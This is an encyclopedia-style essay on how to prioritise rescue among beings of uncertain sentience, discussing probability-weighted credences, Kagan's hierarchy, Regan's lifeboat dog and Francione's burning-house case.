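# Moral Priority Among Beings of Uncertain Sentience: Probability Weighting and the Lifeboat and Burning-House Dilemmas

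## Moral consideration, moral weight and priority

Moral priority among beings of uncertain sentience is a problem in ethics and decision theory. It arises when someone can help only some of those in danger and does not know which of them can feel anything. Its simplest form fits in two lines:

> A flood is rising around a human and a beetle.
> A rescuer has time to carry one of them to dry ground.

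Almost anyone would save a human over a beetle, and few philosophers would object, but they disagree about the reason. The beetle may feel nothing. It may feel something but have far less to lose than the human. Or its losses may count for less, even when they are as large as the human's, because a beetle is a lesser kind of being. All three explanations support saving one human over one beetle, but they lead to different answers when there are a thousand beetles, or when a beetle is the only one in the water.

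A rescue case is a thought experiment in which someone can save some beings and the others will die. Sentience is the capacity for experiences that feel good or bad, such as pleasure and pain. A being has moral standing if others ought to give it moral consideration, which means counting its interests for its own sake when they decide what to do. In *Moral Circle Explosion*, the philosopher Jeff Sebo explains standing by contrasting a person with a painting. People may have a duty not to destroy a painting for the sake of those who care about it, but a duty not to injure a person exists for that person's sake as well. Strong protection therefore does not prove standing, since a government can strictly protect a river for the good of the humans and animals who depend on it.

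In decision theory, a credence is a degree of belief, expressed as a probability between 0 and 1. The expected value of an option is the sum of the values of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. If the rescuer has a credence of 0.2 that the beetle is sentient, and saving it is worth 1 if the beetle is sentient and 0 if it is not, then saving it has an expected value of 0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × 0 = 0.2, though this does not settle whether the rescuer should act on that number.

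### Doubt about the facts and doubt about the values

The rescuer is uncertain both about what it takes to matter and about who has what it takes. Sebo separates these questions in Examining Ethics' *Jeff Sebo* (2025), a podcast interview. The second question is factual, and he reports mixed evidence for insects. Some mantids go on mating while their partner eats them, which suggests that they feel little, but flies seem to benefit from human antidepressants, and an insect's nervous system has hundreds of thousands of neurons. Sebo is very unsure about insects, fairly confident about octopuses, and willing to give nematodes (worms with a few hundred neurons) a low probability above zero.

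Which beings deserve moral consideration is an ethical question that experiments on beetles cannot settle. Sentientists base moral standing on the capacity to feel. Rationalists require language and reason, so they deny a beetle standing even if it suffers. Biocentrists grant standing to all living things, whether or not they feel anything. Doubt about whether beetles can feel therefore matters a great deal under sentientism and very little under the other two theories.

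A rescuer may be unsure both which theory is right and whether the beetle feels, and can try to combine the two doubts. If someone has a credence of 0.9 in sentientism and 0.1 in biocentrism, and thinks it 0.2 likely that the beetle feels, their credence that it has moral standing is 0.9 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.28. Not everyone accepts this procedure. In the Examining Ethics interview, Sebo recounts that some of his critics agree that one should think in terms of risk about a pandemic or the climate, but doubt that the same tools apply to ethics, which may have no objective truths to be uncertain about. He replies that even people who take ethics to be an expression of their own deepest values can be unsure what those values are, or what they will turn out to be after more thought. That seems right, but it shows only that moral uncertainty makes sense, not that the probability of being wrong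 about ethics should enter the calculation in the same way as the probability of being wrong about beetles.

Much of the literature avoids this difficulty by assuming an answer to the ethical question. Sebo, for instance, assumes that sentience is at least sufficient for moral standing, so the only remaining uncertainty is about which beings are sentient.

### Being considerable and being significant

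Even if we knew that the beetle feels, and so that its interests count, we would still have to decide how much they count. The environmental philosopher Kenneth Goodpaster gave this distinction its standard form in his 1978 article "On Being Morally Considerable". He separated a criterion of moral considerability, which determines who or what counts at all, from a criterion of moral significance, which determines how much. He deliberately set significance aside and argued that rationality, humanity and sentience were all too narrow as tests of considerability and that being alive was a better one.

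In *Moral Consideration and the Environment*, Goodpaster (1993) returned to what he had left out. He now described considerability as a matter of perception that determines which beings a decision-maker notices when first surveying a situation. Comparing their claims is a separate, later step, and he complained that people often overlook it and suppose that an environmental ethic is more or less complete once it has settled which beings count. Someone can hold without contradiction that all living things are equally considerable and that humans are much more significant than the rest. Such a person is a biocentrist about who counts and something close to an anthropocentrist about what to do.

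*Theories of Moral Considerability* (1000-Word Philosophy, 2022) points out that knowing for certain that animals deserve moral consideration would not settle whether eating meat is wrong. We would also need to know whether animals have rights, or how to weigh their interests against those of others.

Writers use these terms differently. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Grounds of Moral Status* treats "moral standing" and "moral status" as usually meaning the same thing, and calls "moral considerability" extremely ambiguous because some writers use it for something that comes in degrees. In *For Hierarchy in Animal Ethics*, Shelly Kagan distinguishes standing from status. A being has standing if it counts, and its status is the way or degree in which it counts. Here, moral weight means how much a being's interests or life count in a comparison, assuming it has standing, and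 priority means being first in line for help when there is not enough for all.

A being can have standing and weight and still never get priority. What it is owed then depends on the moral theory, and a later version of the entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes two broad approaches. Utilitarians judge actions by the total welfare they produce, so for them, being morally considerable means having one's interests included in the calculation. If the beetle's interests were counted and saving the human still produced more welfare, the beetle got what it was owed, even though it drowns. On the other approach, a being's standing gives people reasons to act for its sake that come before any such calculation and may conflict with the result. A rescuer who takes this view can save the human and still think the beetle had a claim that went unmet.

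### How much a life weighs

Most modern discussion of weight starts from Peter Singer's *Animal Liberation* (1975) and its principle of equal consideration of interests, which gives equally strong interests equal weight, whoever has them. The principle still allows very unequal treatment of the beings themselves. If an elephant can suffer more than a mouse, a rescuer may save the elephant first because more suffering is at stake, though equal suffering would count equally in either animal. Lancaster University's *IPP 503*, a set of course notes on environmental ethics, gives some of Singer's reasons why the same injury can cause unequal suffering. Humans remember pain and dread it in advance, and one person's pain distresses others who love them. But a human patient can also take comfort from knowing that the pain will soon end, and an animal perhaps cannot.

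Death is harder to compare than pain. In his later work Singer gave special protection to self-conscious beings, who prefer to go on living, and less protection to sentient beings without such preferences. Lancaster University describes this as a move away from equality towards a hierarchy. On another reading, the principle has not changed. A being with no preference about its future lacks an interest that a self-conscious being has, so there are no equal interests to treat equally.

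Singer's principle leaves open how much different beings have at stake in their lives. In *The Moral Circle* (2025), Sebo describes two answers that are both compatible with the principle.

On the equal-weight view, every life with moral standing has equal moral weight. The argument for it is that each species has its own form of life and only standards internal to that form can measure how well a life goes, so there is no neutral scale on which a human life ranks above a mouse's. The best possible life for a mouse is better for the mouse than a human life would be, and the reverse is true for a human.

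The chief objection is that if two lives weigh the same and nothing else separates them, a rescuer ought to toss a coin. *Interspecific Justice and Intrinsic Value*, an essay on environmental ethics, doubts that anyone recommends a coin toss between a normal human and a normal mouse, and adds that no one should. Few people now doubt that mice feel, so doubt about sentience cannot explain this verdict. Someone who would toss a coin only between a human and a chimpanzee has already ranked the chimpanzee above the mouse and must have some ground for doing so, and the same ground may rank the human above the chimpanzee. Even Tom Regan, who held that all animals with rights have equal inherent value, would put a dog out of an overcrowded lifeboat before a human.

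A defender of equal weight could reply that moral weight covers only what a life is worth to the one who lives it. The human might still come first because of the rescuer's relationships, the rescuer's greater knowledge of how to help some victims, or the rescue's effects on third parties. This reply is awkward because most people would save the human even if he were a stranger with no family.

The unequal-weight view explains more directly why the human comes first. Some beings can feel more at any one time, or live longer, and so have more to lose. The human would lose more, so saving the human first doesn't favour a species as such. But nobody knows how to measure the difference. Ten times as many neurons might go with five, ten or twenty times as much welfare at a given moment. Lifespan is also an uncertain guide, since some brains run faster than others and may fit more experience into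 a year.

Kagan has a more fundamental objection, the argument from distribution, which Sebo (2019) sets out in a review of Kagan's *How to Count Animals, more or less*. Many people think that it matters how welfare is spread among individuals as well as how much of it there is. Some hold, for example, that a benefit matters more when it goes to someone who is worse off. If mice can have only a little welfare, they are worse off than almost every human, so a view that combines this principle with equal weight for equal interests implies that mice should often come first in line for help. This is a serious problem for the equal-weight view, because the mouse's smaller capacity for welfare explains why the human has more to lose but also makes the mouse worse off. Someone who holds the view can give up the principle about distribution or accept the result about mice, and Kagan finds neither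 plausible.

Kagan defends a hierarchical view, on which the same pain or pleasure counts for more in a being of higher status. One of his formulas multiplies a being's welfare by its degree of status. He uses "unitarianism" for the view that everyone with standing has the same status, so the equal-weight and unequal-weight views are both unitarian. On his view, a person's status depends on individual capacities, such as the capacity for welfare and for agency (setting and pursuing goals), and not directly on species membership. His main abstract argument is that the features that give a being standing come in degrees, so those who have more of these features should count for more unless there is some special reason to think otherwise.

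Invented numbers bring out how the three views differ. Say that a human has 100 units of welfare at stake in a rescue and a mouse has 5, that the human's status is 1 and the mouse's is 0.1, and that there is no doubt that mice feel. If welfare adds up across individuals, the number of mice that would balance one human is:

| View of moral weight | Weight of the human | Weight of one mouse | Mice that balance one human |
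|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weight | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Unequal weight | 100 | 5 | 20 |
| Hierarchy | 100 × 1 = 100 | 5 × 0.1 = 0.5 | 200 |

The bottom row shows why Sebo describes hierarchy as a kind of "double counting". The mouse's smaller capacities first reduce what it has at stake, and then reduce what each unit of that stake is worth. Much of Kagan's case for hierarchy consists of judgements about simple conflicts, such as one human against one fish, and Sebo also argues that these are exactly the judgements that human bias distorts. People notice happiness more readily in humans, and they know that a higher status for animals would force them to change almost everything about how they live. Kagan could tell people to adjust their judgements upwards to compensate, but they would have to decide how far by intuition, which the bias also affects.

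This is a serious problem for any argument built on rescue cases, including Kagan's. It does less damage to his abstract argument, which doesn't depend on the fish example. The weak point of that argument is the step from having more of a feature to counting for more. A unitarian can reply that greater capacities matter only because they give a being more to gain or lose.

Kagan grants that hierarchy also has three implications that might trouble people. Beings with greater capacities than ours would outrank us, though he does not think this should bother anyone. Humans with very severe cognitive impairments would have a lower status than other humans, though he tries to soften this by giving some weight to the fact that they could have been persons. And since ordinary adults differ in their capacities, some would have a slightly higher status than others. Kagan is mostly content to disregard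 differences that small, but for readers who remain uneasy he suggests letting status rise in steps, with perhaps five or six levels and all normal adult humans on the same one. He calls the way people treat animals now "a moral horror of unspeakable proportions" and insists that none of this excuses it.

### Varying the numbers

Doubt about whether a being is sentient is separate from the moral weight of its loss, although the two are easy to confuse. Suppose a rescuer has a credence of 0.2 that a being has as much to lose as a human, and otherwise thinks it has nothing to lose. The expected loss from leaving it behind is 0.2 of a human's loss, the same as if the rescuer were certain that it had one fifth as much to lose. But in the first case the actual loss is either as great as a human's death or zero, while in the second the rescuer knows that a smaller loss has occurred.

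We can isolate the effect of doubt about sentience by holding everything else equal. A rescuer in the flood can save either one human, whose sentience is certain, or all of *n* other beings. The rescuer has a credence of 0.2 that each of these beings is sentient, and each, if sentient, has exactly as much at stake as the human. A real beetle would hardly meet this last condition, but imposing it ensures that differences in moral weight cannot explain the choice.

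One kind of rescuer uses certainty of sentience only to break ties. This rescuer counts every being that may well be sentient as one. In a choice between one human and one such being, the counts are equal, so the rescuer saves the human, whose sentience is certain. But the rescuer would save two such beings over one human.

A rescuer who uses the credence as a multiplier compares 1 with 0.2 × *n*. The human comes first up to *n* = 4, the sides balance at *n* = 5, and the doubtful beings come first from *n* = 6 onwards. In general, the choice reverses when *n* exceeds one divided by the credence. The expected value is the same whether the beings' sentience is linked, so that either all of them feel or none does, or independent. But the chance that none of them is sentient is very different. With six beings, it is 0.8 if their sentience is linked and 0.8⁶, or about 0.26, if it is independent.

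A rescuer who gives the human strict priority puts the human first, however many others there are. Defenders of such rankings usually refuse to aggregate, that is, to add up interests across individuals. On this view, a migraine is worse than any number of mild headaches because no one with a mild headache suffers as much as the person with the migraine. This defence is harder to apply here because, by stipulation, each being of uncertain sentience would lose as much as the human if it can lose anything. A defender of strict priority would have to argue either that a one-in-five chance of a great loss is itself a small complaint, or that certain sentience takes precedence over uncertain sentience as such.

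The last possibility is exclusion, the view that beings of uncertain sentience count for nothing until someone settles the question. Kagan distinguishes a similar view, that animals have no moral standing at all, from both hierarchy and unitarianism, because those two views assume that animals have standing and disagree about how much they count.

| What is at risk | Tie-breaker | Multiplier | Strict priority | Exclusion |
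|---|---|---|---|---|
| One human or 1 doubtful being | Human | Human (1 against 0.2) | Human | Human |
| One human or 2 doubtful beings | Beings | Human (1 against 0.4) | Human | Human |
| One human or 5 doubtful beings | Beings | Either (1 against 1) | Human | Human |
| One human or 6 doubtful beings | Beings | Beings (1 against 1.2) | Human | Human |
| One human or 1,000 doubtful beings | Beings | Beings (1 against 200) | Human | Human |
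| 1 doubtful being, no human | Being | Being | Being | No reason to help for its own sake |

All four rescuers make the same choice in the top row, so saving a human before a single being of doubtful sentience reveals almost nothing about what that being is due. Anyone who argues from "you would save the human" to "so the animal does not matter" has skipped every question in the rows beneath. Raising *n* distinguishes the tie-breaker from the multiplier, and both from the rescuers in the two right-hand columns.

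Rescue dilemmas can also test what people mean by a principle of priority. Sebo recommends considering every being with a non-negligible chance of mattering while prioritising those more likely to matter, "all else equal". This could mean a tie-breaker that applies only when numbers and other factors are equal, or a multiplier that weights each being by its probability of mattering. The two readings agree when the choice is between one human and one beetle, but differ when it is between one human and two beetles.

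Once the stakes are no longer assumed to be equal, the test cannot separate credence from weight. Someone who switches sides above ten beings may have a credence of 0.1 that the beings can feel and believe that each has as much to lose as a human. Or they may have a credence of 0.2 and believe that each has half as much to lose. The reversal point is the same in both cases because it depends only on the product of credence and weight.

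Strict priority for human lives and exclusion give the same verdict at every value of *n* when a human life is on the other side, so their columns are identical there. They differ only when no human life is at stake. If a rescuer can save either a beetle or their own hat, someone who believes in strict priority saves the beetle, because it counts even though human lives come first, while someone who believes in exclusion has no reason to prefer the beetle for its own sake. If there are ten beetles on one bank and one on the other, a believer in strict priority can think it better to save the ten, but exclusion gives no reason to do so for the beetles' sake.

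The difference is large in practice, because most decisions that affect animals of doubtful sentience do not put a human life at stake. It shrinks if strict priority extends to lesser human interests. Someone who puts every human interest first, even an interest in hats, nominally grants the beetle moral standing but would help it only when no human loses anything as a result.

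## The lifeboat: four humans and a dog

The American philosopher Tom Regan defended a form of strict priority in *The Case for Animal Rights* (1983), a book that also demands an end to farming animals and experimenting on them. In his example, which Futility Closet's *Decision Time* (2011) reprints, five survivors are in a lifeboat that can support only four. They all weigh about the same and take up about the same space. Four are normal adult humans and the fifth is a dog. If nobody goes overboard, all five will die. Regan's answer is that the dog should go. (Garrett Hardin's "lifeboat ethics" concerns a different question, whether rich nations should aid poor ones.)

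Exactly one passenger dies no matter who is thrown out, since throwing out a human would save the other three humans and the dog. The choice is therefore between one human's death and one dog's death, not between four lives and one. Hardly anyone doubts that dogs can feel, so doubt about sentience doesn't affect the answer.

### Equal value and unequal loss

Regan's first premise is that all five passengers have equal inherent value, the value an individual has as an end in itself, however happy, talented or useful it is. Every "subject-of-a-life" has this value. Such a being has beliefs, desires, memory, emotions, a sense of its own future, the ability to act for its goals, and a life that can go well or badly for it. Being a subject-of-a-life therefore requires much more than sentience. In the preface to a later edition of *The Case for Animal Rights*, Regan (2004) says he draws the line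 at mentally normal mammals of a year or more because they clearly qualify, wherever the exact boundary lies. He thinks birds qualify too and fish may.

Regan holds that inherent value does not come in degrees, so a more intelligent subject-of-a-life has no more of it than any other. This value gives each of them a right to respectful treatment. From that right he derives a prima facie right not to be harmed, which holds unless something morally weightier overrides it.

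Regan's second premise is that death harms an individual by closing off opportunities for satisfaction, and that the harm is greater when those opportunities are more numerous and more varied. He thought no reasonable person would deny that any of the four humans would lose more by dying than the dog would. He applied the same measure among humans, and considered the untimely death of a woman in the prime of life a greater harm than the death of her senile mother.

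He then needed a rule for cases in which someone with a right not to be harmed will suffer harm whatever anyone does. He offered two, and both appear in full in a paper by the philosopher Rem Edwards, in *Tom Regan's Seafaring Dog and (Un)Equal Inherent Worth*:

- **The miniride principle** (short for "minimise overriding") covers comparable harms. Special considerations aside, if each innocent individual faces a comparable harm, one ought to override the rights of the few rather than the rights of the many.
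- **The worse-off principle** covers unequal harms. Special considerations aside, if the few would end up worse off than any of the many would, one ought to override the rights of the many.

The miniride principle implies that a rescuer who can reach only one of two rafts should go to the one carrying two people rather than one. The worse-off principle implies that a rescuer should save one person from death rather than a thousand people from a broken finger each. Regan thinks a human's death and the dog's death are not comparable harms in the lifeboat case, so the dog, which has less to lose, should go overboard. He rejects drawing straws because he thinks no reasonable person would give the dog an equal chance.

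*Environmental Egalitarianism and 'Who do you Save?' Dilemmas* (Michael, 1997) explains why this is not the utilitarian reasoning that Regan opposed, even though the amount of future satisfaction determines who dies. Regan recognises no duty to produce as much satisfaction as possible. His rescuer has to harm one of two beings with equal inherent value, and respects both by doing the lesser harm. Satisfaction matters only as a measure of how great each harm is.

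### A million dogs

The worse-off principle compares individuals one at a time, so adding dogs makes no difference. The utilitarian web page *Regan Answered* quotes Regan's conclusion that "the million dogs should be thrown overboard and the four humans saved". *O dilema do bote salva-vidas* (Trindade and Cardoso, 2012) reproduces the reason he gave in 2004, which is that no individual suffers the million deaths together. Each dog suffers only its own loss, which is smaller than the loss each human would suffer.

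In the table, a human who dies loses 100 units of welfare and a dog loses 10. These figures are only illustrative, and the last row reverses them.

| Who is at risk | Loss to each individual | Regan's principles | Adding up the losses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 human or 1 dog | 100 against 10 | Save the human | Save the human (100 against 10) |
| 1 human or 10 dogs | 100 against 10 | Save the human | Either (100 against 100) |
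| 1 human or 1,000,000 dogs | 100 against 10 | Save the human | Save the dogs (100 against 10,000,000) |
| 1 exceptional dog or 1,000,000 humans | 100 against 10 | Save the dog | Save the humans (100 against 10,000,000) |

The last row is Regan's own example, from a letter that The New York Review of Books printed in April 1985 with an answer from Peter Singer, who had reviewed the book there in January. Regan wrote that it would not be wrong to throw a million humans overboard to save one dog, provided that each human would lose less by dying than the dog would. This shows that he was not favouring humans as a species, but it doesn't make the verdict about the million dogs any easier to accept.

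Regan's definition of comparable harms raises a further difficulty. He calls two harms comparable when they reduce welfare equally. Taken literally, this means that if one person would lose 100 units of welfare and a million others would lose 99 each, the million must die. His remark about the mother and daughter would then commit him to saving one woman in her prime over a million senile women. If he replied that harms are comparable when they are roughly equal, he would need a cut-off, and a tiny difference in what each individual has to lose could determine whether the number of deaths matters at all.

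The philosopher Daniel Kary has argued both for and against the million-dog verdict. In his doctoral dissertation, *Direct Moral Standing and Regan's Lifeboat Cases* (2018), he separates it from the verdict about one dog. He argues that the greater value of human experiences might explain why one human comes before one dog, but not why a human comes before a million dogs, because the dogs have so many experiences between them. He considers the objection that dogs' experiences are too alike for their value to accumulate, and replies that they are varied enough, especially across different dogs. He concludes that the million-dog verdict is wrong, and that humans and their experiences are worth much more than dogs and theirs, but not immeasurably more.

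Kary (2020), in *Regan's Lifeboat Case and the Additive Assumption*, offers the argument from variety in defence of Regan. The usual objection to Regan assumes that the value of a whole is the sum of the values of its parts, which is not always true. A second copy of a book, for example, adds little to a library. If dogs' experiences lack variety, one human's possible experiences might be worth more than those of any number of dogs. Kary (2024), in *Rejecting an Additive Solution to Regan's Lifeboat Case*, returns to this solution and finds it more plausible than Regan's own but still unconvincing.

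Kary's later view seems right. A second copy of a book adds little to a library because readers already have the first, but a drowning dog loses no less because other dogs have led similar lives. Regan has particular reason to agree, since his case for ignoring numbers is that only losses to individuals matter. The library argument would also apply to humans, and would imply that a million people with much the same routines are worth little more than a few of them.

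### Whether equal value survives

Edwards argues that Regan abandons his first premise in the lifeboat case. If the dog has inherent value, its death destroys that value as well as its future satisfactions, and the loss of inherent value is as great for the dog as for a human. But Regan mentions only the lost satisfactions when he explains why death is bad. Edwards suspects that he lets the two equal values cancel out and then compares only how much satisfaction each life would contain. Regan had accused utilitarians of treating individuals in just this way, as mere receptacles for good experiences. Edwards says that if the passengers really are equals, they should draw straws.

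Counting the omitted loss of inherent value would not by itself save the dog. Suppose this loss counts for 1,000 on the scale used above. The human then loses 1,100 and the dog 1,010, so the human still loses more. But the two harms are now nearly equal, and if nearly equal harms are comparable, two dogs would take priority over one human under the miniride principle.

Regan would refuse to do this sum, because he held that inherent value and satisfaction cannot be measured on one scale. He would still have to explain why destroying something so valuable does not add to the harm. Michael's reading suggests that inherent value is the reason harming a being matters, while lost satisfaction measures how much the being is harmed, so inherent value is not a further loss to count. This makes Regan's position consistent, but equal inherent value then has no influence on who dies.

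Edwards would drop the equality. He thinks being a subject-of-a-life comes in degrees, because every capacity on Regan's list does, and that a human therefore has more inherent worth than a dog as well as more to lose. This is close to Kagan's hierarchy, and Sebo's complaint about double counting applies to it too. It doesn't justify the million-dog verdict either. Kary's dissertation rejects the idea that one human could have more inherent value than a million dogs.

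*Jamieson (pp. 116-20) on Regan's Rights Theory*, a set of course notes on the philosopher Dale Jamieson's criticism of Regan, asks whether Regan can maintain equal inherent worth if hundreds of dogs must go overboard before one human. The notes also report Jamieson's objection about the duty to help. Regan held that people must defend animals when a moral agent threatens their rights, but not when the threat is natural, so people need not protect gazelles from lions. Jamieson objects that humans have a right to be rescued from avalanches, falling trees and grizzly bears, which makes their rights stronger than those of animals. This inequality may matter more in practice than the one in the lifeboat. On the view Jamieson describes, a dog swept away by a river would have no right to a place even in a half-empty boat.

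The legal scholar Gary Francione, who has his own burning-house case, shares Regan's aim of abolishing the institutional exploitation of animals. But in *Comparable Harm and Equal Inherent Value* (1995), he objects to Regan's treatment of the dog. As Trindade and Cardoso present his objection, Regan introduced the concept of the subject-of-a-life to put humans and animals on an equal footing, then used the worse-off principle to let certain human characteristics justify unequal consideration. They add that the same move could settle any conflict between a human and an animal in the human's favour. That goes too far, because the worse-off principle favours whoever has more to lose, so it would protect a dog's life against a human's wish for a fur coat.

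### Whose life offers more

Regan's measure also has trouble with particular lives. Edwards recounts an example by Judith Barad-Andrade in which the four humans work on the same assembly line, are cynical and friendless, and spend their free time watching television. The dog has a loving human family and puppies waiting at home, enjoys car rides and new places, and recently rescued a young friend from a burning building. Regan can answer that he counts opportunities, not what people make of them, and that the four could still take up music or fall in love.

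The philosopher Sapontzis raised a harder objection, that dogs may have the same possible sources of satisfaction as humans. Regan replied in 2004 that rational beings have one more, the satisfaction of thinking impartially about moral choices. Abbate argues in *Comparing Lives and Epistemic Limitations* that this reply creates a worse problem. According to some psychologists and philosophers, many women find more fulfilment in care and close relationships than in applying impartial principles. On Regan's view, their lives would have less value than those of people who enjoy impartial reasoning. Oppressed people would also rank below the privileged, because they often have fewer opportunities for "higher" satisfactions.

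Abbate considers two answers on Regan's behalf. The first is that other research finds only small differences between men and women in moral reasoning. The second is that anyone able to reason impartially has the opportunity for this satisfaction. Abbate replies that being able to do something is not the same as being able to enjoy it. The point about oppression is stronger, because it doesn't depend on disputed psychology. If someone's opportunities depend on their circumstances, a prisoner has less to lose than his jailer. Regan could count only what an individual could enjoy in better circumstances, but he would need a principled reason to ignore their actual circumstances.

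Abbate recommends that Regan stop comparing the value of lives altogether. But then neither of Regan's principles would apply to the lifeboat, since a rescuer must know whether two harms are comparable or unequal to use either one. The passengers would have to draw straws or choose on some ground unrelated to what each would lose.

### The case against equally valuable lives

Michael uses the lifeboat case to argue against the equal-weight view, raising the familiar objection that it would give a human and a dog equal claims to be saved. He still accepts equal consideration, as Singer and Regan both do in different ways, but criticizes egalitarians for not distinguishing it carefully enough from equal weight.

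He argues that lives must differ in value whichever moral theory one starts from. If the right act is always the one that does the most good, and saving the human is right, then, leaving aside the effects on others, the human's life must contain more value. If we instead have equal duties not to harm the human and the dog, only the size of each harm can decide which to save, so the human must have something more valuable to lose.

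An egalitarian about the value of lives might look for some other reason to save the human. The rescuer may have promised to protect the human or owe them gratitude, but the verdict is the same when the human is a stranger. The philosopher James Sterba defends a limited preference for one's own species on the ground that members of every species show it. Michael replies that animals are not moral agents, so their behaviour is a poor guide to what people ought to do. Such a preference also would not explain why a rescuer should save a chimpanzee before an earthworm.

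Michael admits that he cannot conclusively show that only the size of the harm could explain the verdict. His main evidence is that people save the human in almost every version of the story, so the explanation must be something that all the versions share. But every version also has a human rescuer and a human victim. Michael sets this aside because acting on it would be speciesist, but even a bad justification can influence people's judgements. The case of the chimpanzee and the earthworm is better evidence because no human is in danger, although Michael concedes that some people may see nothing wrong with saving the worm.

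### Lifeboats and laboratories

Singer's main charge in 1985 was that Regan was inconsistent, because he would throw a dog overboard to save humans but opposed every experiment that harms a dog to save humans. Regan answered in The New York Review of Books that the risks arise differently. In the boat, the dog runs the same risk as everyone else, and nobody has forced or tricked it aboard. In a laboratory, people treat an animal as a resource by forcing it to run a risk it would not otherwise face so that others can benefit.

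In 2004 Regan called conflicts like the lifeboat "prevention cases". As Abbate quotes his definition, these are situations in which an innocent subject-of-a-life will be harmed whatever anyone decides, including doing nothing. He held that differences in the value of lives matter only in such extreme cases, so they do not justify the routine use of animals for food, fashion or research.

Singer tried to construct an experiment that meets Regan's conditions. A fatal new virus infects both dogs and humans, and scientists can save some of the sick only by carrying out lethal experiments on others. All are in equal danger and nobody has coerced them. Singer argued that Regan must allow the experiment on a dog and, because he gives no weight to numbers, on a million dogs rather than on one human. A utilitarian would at some point judge the dogs' combined losses to be greater than the human's.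 Regan's supposedly abolitionist view would therefore permit more animal experiments in this situation than Singer's. Singer also borrowed Jamieson's point that nobody pulling drowning animals or people into a boat would first ask whether they had fallen into the water or been pushed.

Regan repeated in 2004 that bringing an animal into a laboratory for human benefit already violates its rights. Gayle Dean-Bass, a reader commenting on Regan's preface, changed the story so that this argument no longer applies. In the new version, the dog is in the laboratory only as a researcher's companion. Everyone there, including the dog, catches an unknown illness, and one of them must become an experimental subject to save the rest. Regan thanked his commenters but did not answer the objection.

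Regan could have distinguished the cases by whether the humans need the dog. The people in the boat would be just as safe if it had never come aboard, but the patients need its body because there is no cure without a test subject. This explains why an experiment treats the dog as a resource even if nobody wronged it beforehand, and it makes it irrelevant whether anyone was pushed. Regan would still have to explain why a million healthy dogs may die to make room in a boat when not one sick dog may die for a cure.

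None of this shows that the lifeboat justifies the ordinary use of animals. Another commenter on the preface imagines a boat carrying three humans, aged 8 months, 18 years and 80 years. Whichever of them ought to go overboard, nobody would infer that scientists may experiment on that person in ordinary circumstances. Edwards gives less weight to the distinction between emergencies and ordinary circumstances. He describes the earth as a giant lifeboat in which some must die so that others can live, and he accepts experiments that have a reasonable chance of saving lives. When Regan objects that animals have not volunteered for drug tests, Edwards replies that Regan never asked whether the dog had volunteered to go to sea.

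But most animals in laboratories and on farms are in no danger until someone puts them there, so nearly all of their situations are unlike a shared emergency. Singer agreed that such hypothetical cases have no practical significance, and said he and Regan fully agreed about existing practices. Clement, in *After Regan*, a review of later essays on Regan's work, asks advocates to consider how well the assumptions behind such arguments fit the world and how people might use them to reinforce existing injustices.

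### Last place without doubt about sentience

Everyone in this dispute accepts that the dog can feel. Regan gives it the same inherent value as the humans and a right not to be harmed, but still ranks it last for rescue. Singer gives its interests equal consideration and would also normally save the human first. Ranking a being low for rescue is therefore not evidence that the rescuer thinks the being is unlikely to be sentient or denies it moral standing.

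Probability weighting can even rank a being that certainly feels below one that may not. Suppose the last place in the boat must go either to the dog, which would lose a tenth of what a human would, or to an unfamiliar creature. The rescuer thinks there is a 0.2 probability that the creature would lose as much as a human and a 0.8 probability that it would lose nothing. If a human's loss counts as 1, the expected loss is 0.1 for the dog and 0.2 for the creature, so a rescuer who weights losses by their probability gives the place to the creature.

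## The burning house and the burning fertility clinic

In Gary Francione's best-known case, a house is on fire with a human and an animal inside, and a rescuer has time to carry out only one of them. The four humans in Regan's lifeboat are strangers, but the subtitle of Francione's *Introduction to Animal Rights* (2000), *Your Child or the Dog?*, makes the human the reader's own child. Francione accepts that people may save the child. He also argues that they should stop using animals for food, clothing, entertainment and research, and some of his critics think the first position undermines the second.

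Some philosophers use an imagined fire in a fertility clinic to make the same kind of argument about human embryos. Most people would save a child before a tray of frozen embryos, and these philosophers infer that embryos lack full moral status. The replies to the two arguments are much the same.

### The child and the dog

Francione's central claim is that every sentient being has a right not to be treated as a resource, meaning a thing that exists only for the ends of others. *Animals--Property or Persons?* (Francione, 2004) argues that sentience is enough for this right, which is a lower bar than Regan sets.

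In the appendix to his book, available online as Abolitionist Approach's *Excerpt from Introduction to Animal Rights*, Francione explains that the right gives neither humans nor animals a general claim to help. (American law usually does not require a passer-by to roll over a stranger who is drowning in a puddle.) The right also does not stop anyone from preferring a human to an animal in a true emergency, as long as humans did not create the conflict by treating the animal as a resource. It therefore forbids breeding dogs for their fur but does not require a parent to rescue the dog from a fire.

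Francione's fullest argument for separating whom we would rescue from whom we may use is a reply to Professor Robert Jensen. Jensen doubted that anyone really believes in the equality of all mammals, and proposed a test in which a rat, a pig, a dog and a child are in front of an oncoming truck and you can save only one. In Abolitionist Approach's *Robert Jensen and Species Equality*, Francione answers that saving the child has no bearing on whether we may eat the other three. He then puts two humans in front of the truck, a very old person and a baby. Choosing to save the baby would not show that we may turn old people into food, shoes or forced organ donors. He also imagines two babies, one of them Jensen's own. Jensen would save his own child, but that would not make it acceptable to treat the other baby as a resource.

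These counterexamples succeed. In each, a rescuer prefers one being to another, yet the one left behind keeps its full right not to be used. A rescuer's preference therefore cannot by itself show that a being lacks that right.

These cases are less helpful in explaining why the human comes first. The baby presumably comes before the old person because it has more life ahead of it, and Jensen's child comes first because it is his. If the first explanation also applies to the choice between a human and a dog, then the dog has less to lose by dying, a claim that Francione's opponents say he denies. If the second applies, saving the human is a permissible preference like a parent's, and a rescuer with no ties to either would have no reason to choose the human. Most people still think that such a rescuer ought to save the human.

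Francione also changes who is in the house. The variations in West Side Spirit's *Gary L. Francione, the Animal Rights Movement's Contrarian* include a choice between a beloved pet and Hitler, between a healthy puppy and a human with a day or two to live, and between a million puppies and one human. Anyone whose answer changes was not simply following the rule that humans come first. Someone who leaves Hitler in the fire need not think humans in general matter less than dogs.

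Francione's other main claim is that fires are a poor model for how people treat animals, because humans create most of their conflicts with animals. Someone who can eat beans instead of beef is not choosing which of two victims to save. *Slaughterhouse Jive*, a review in The New Republic, quotes Francione's term for such cases, "false conflicts", and criticizes the book's subtitle as misleading because his concern is not with conflicts like the one between a child and a dog in a fire.

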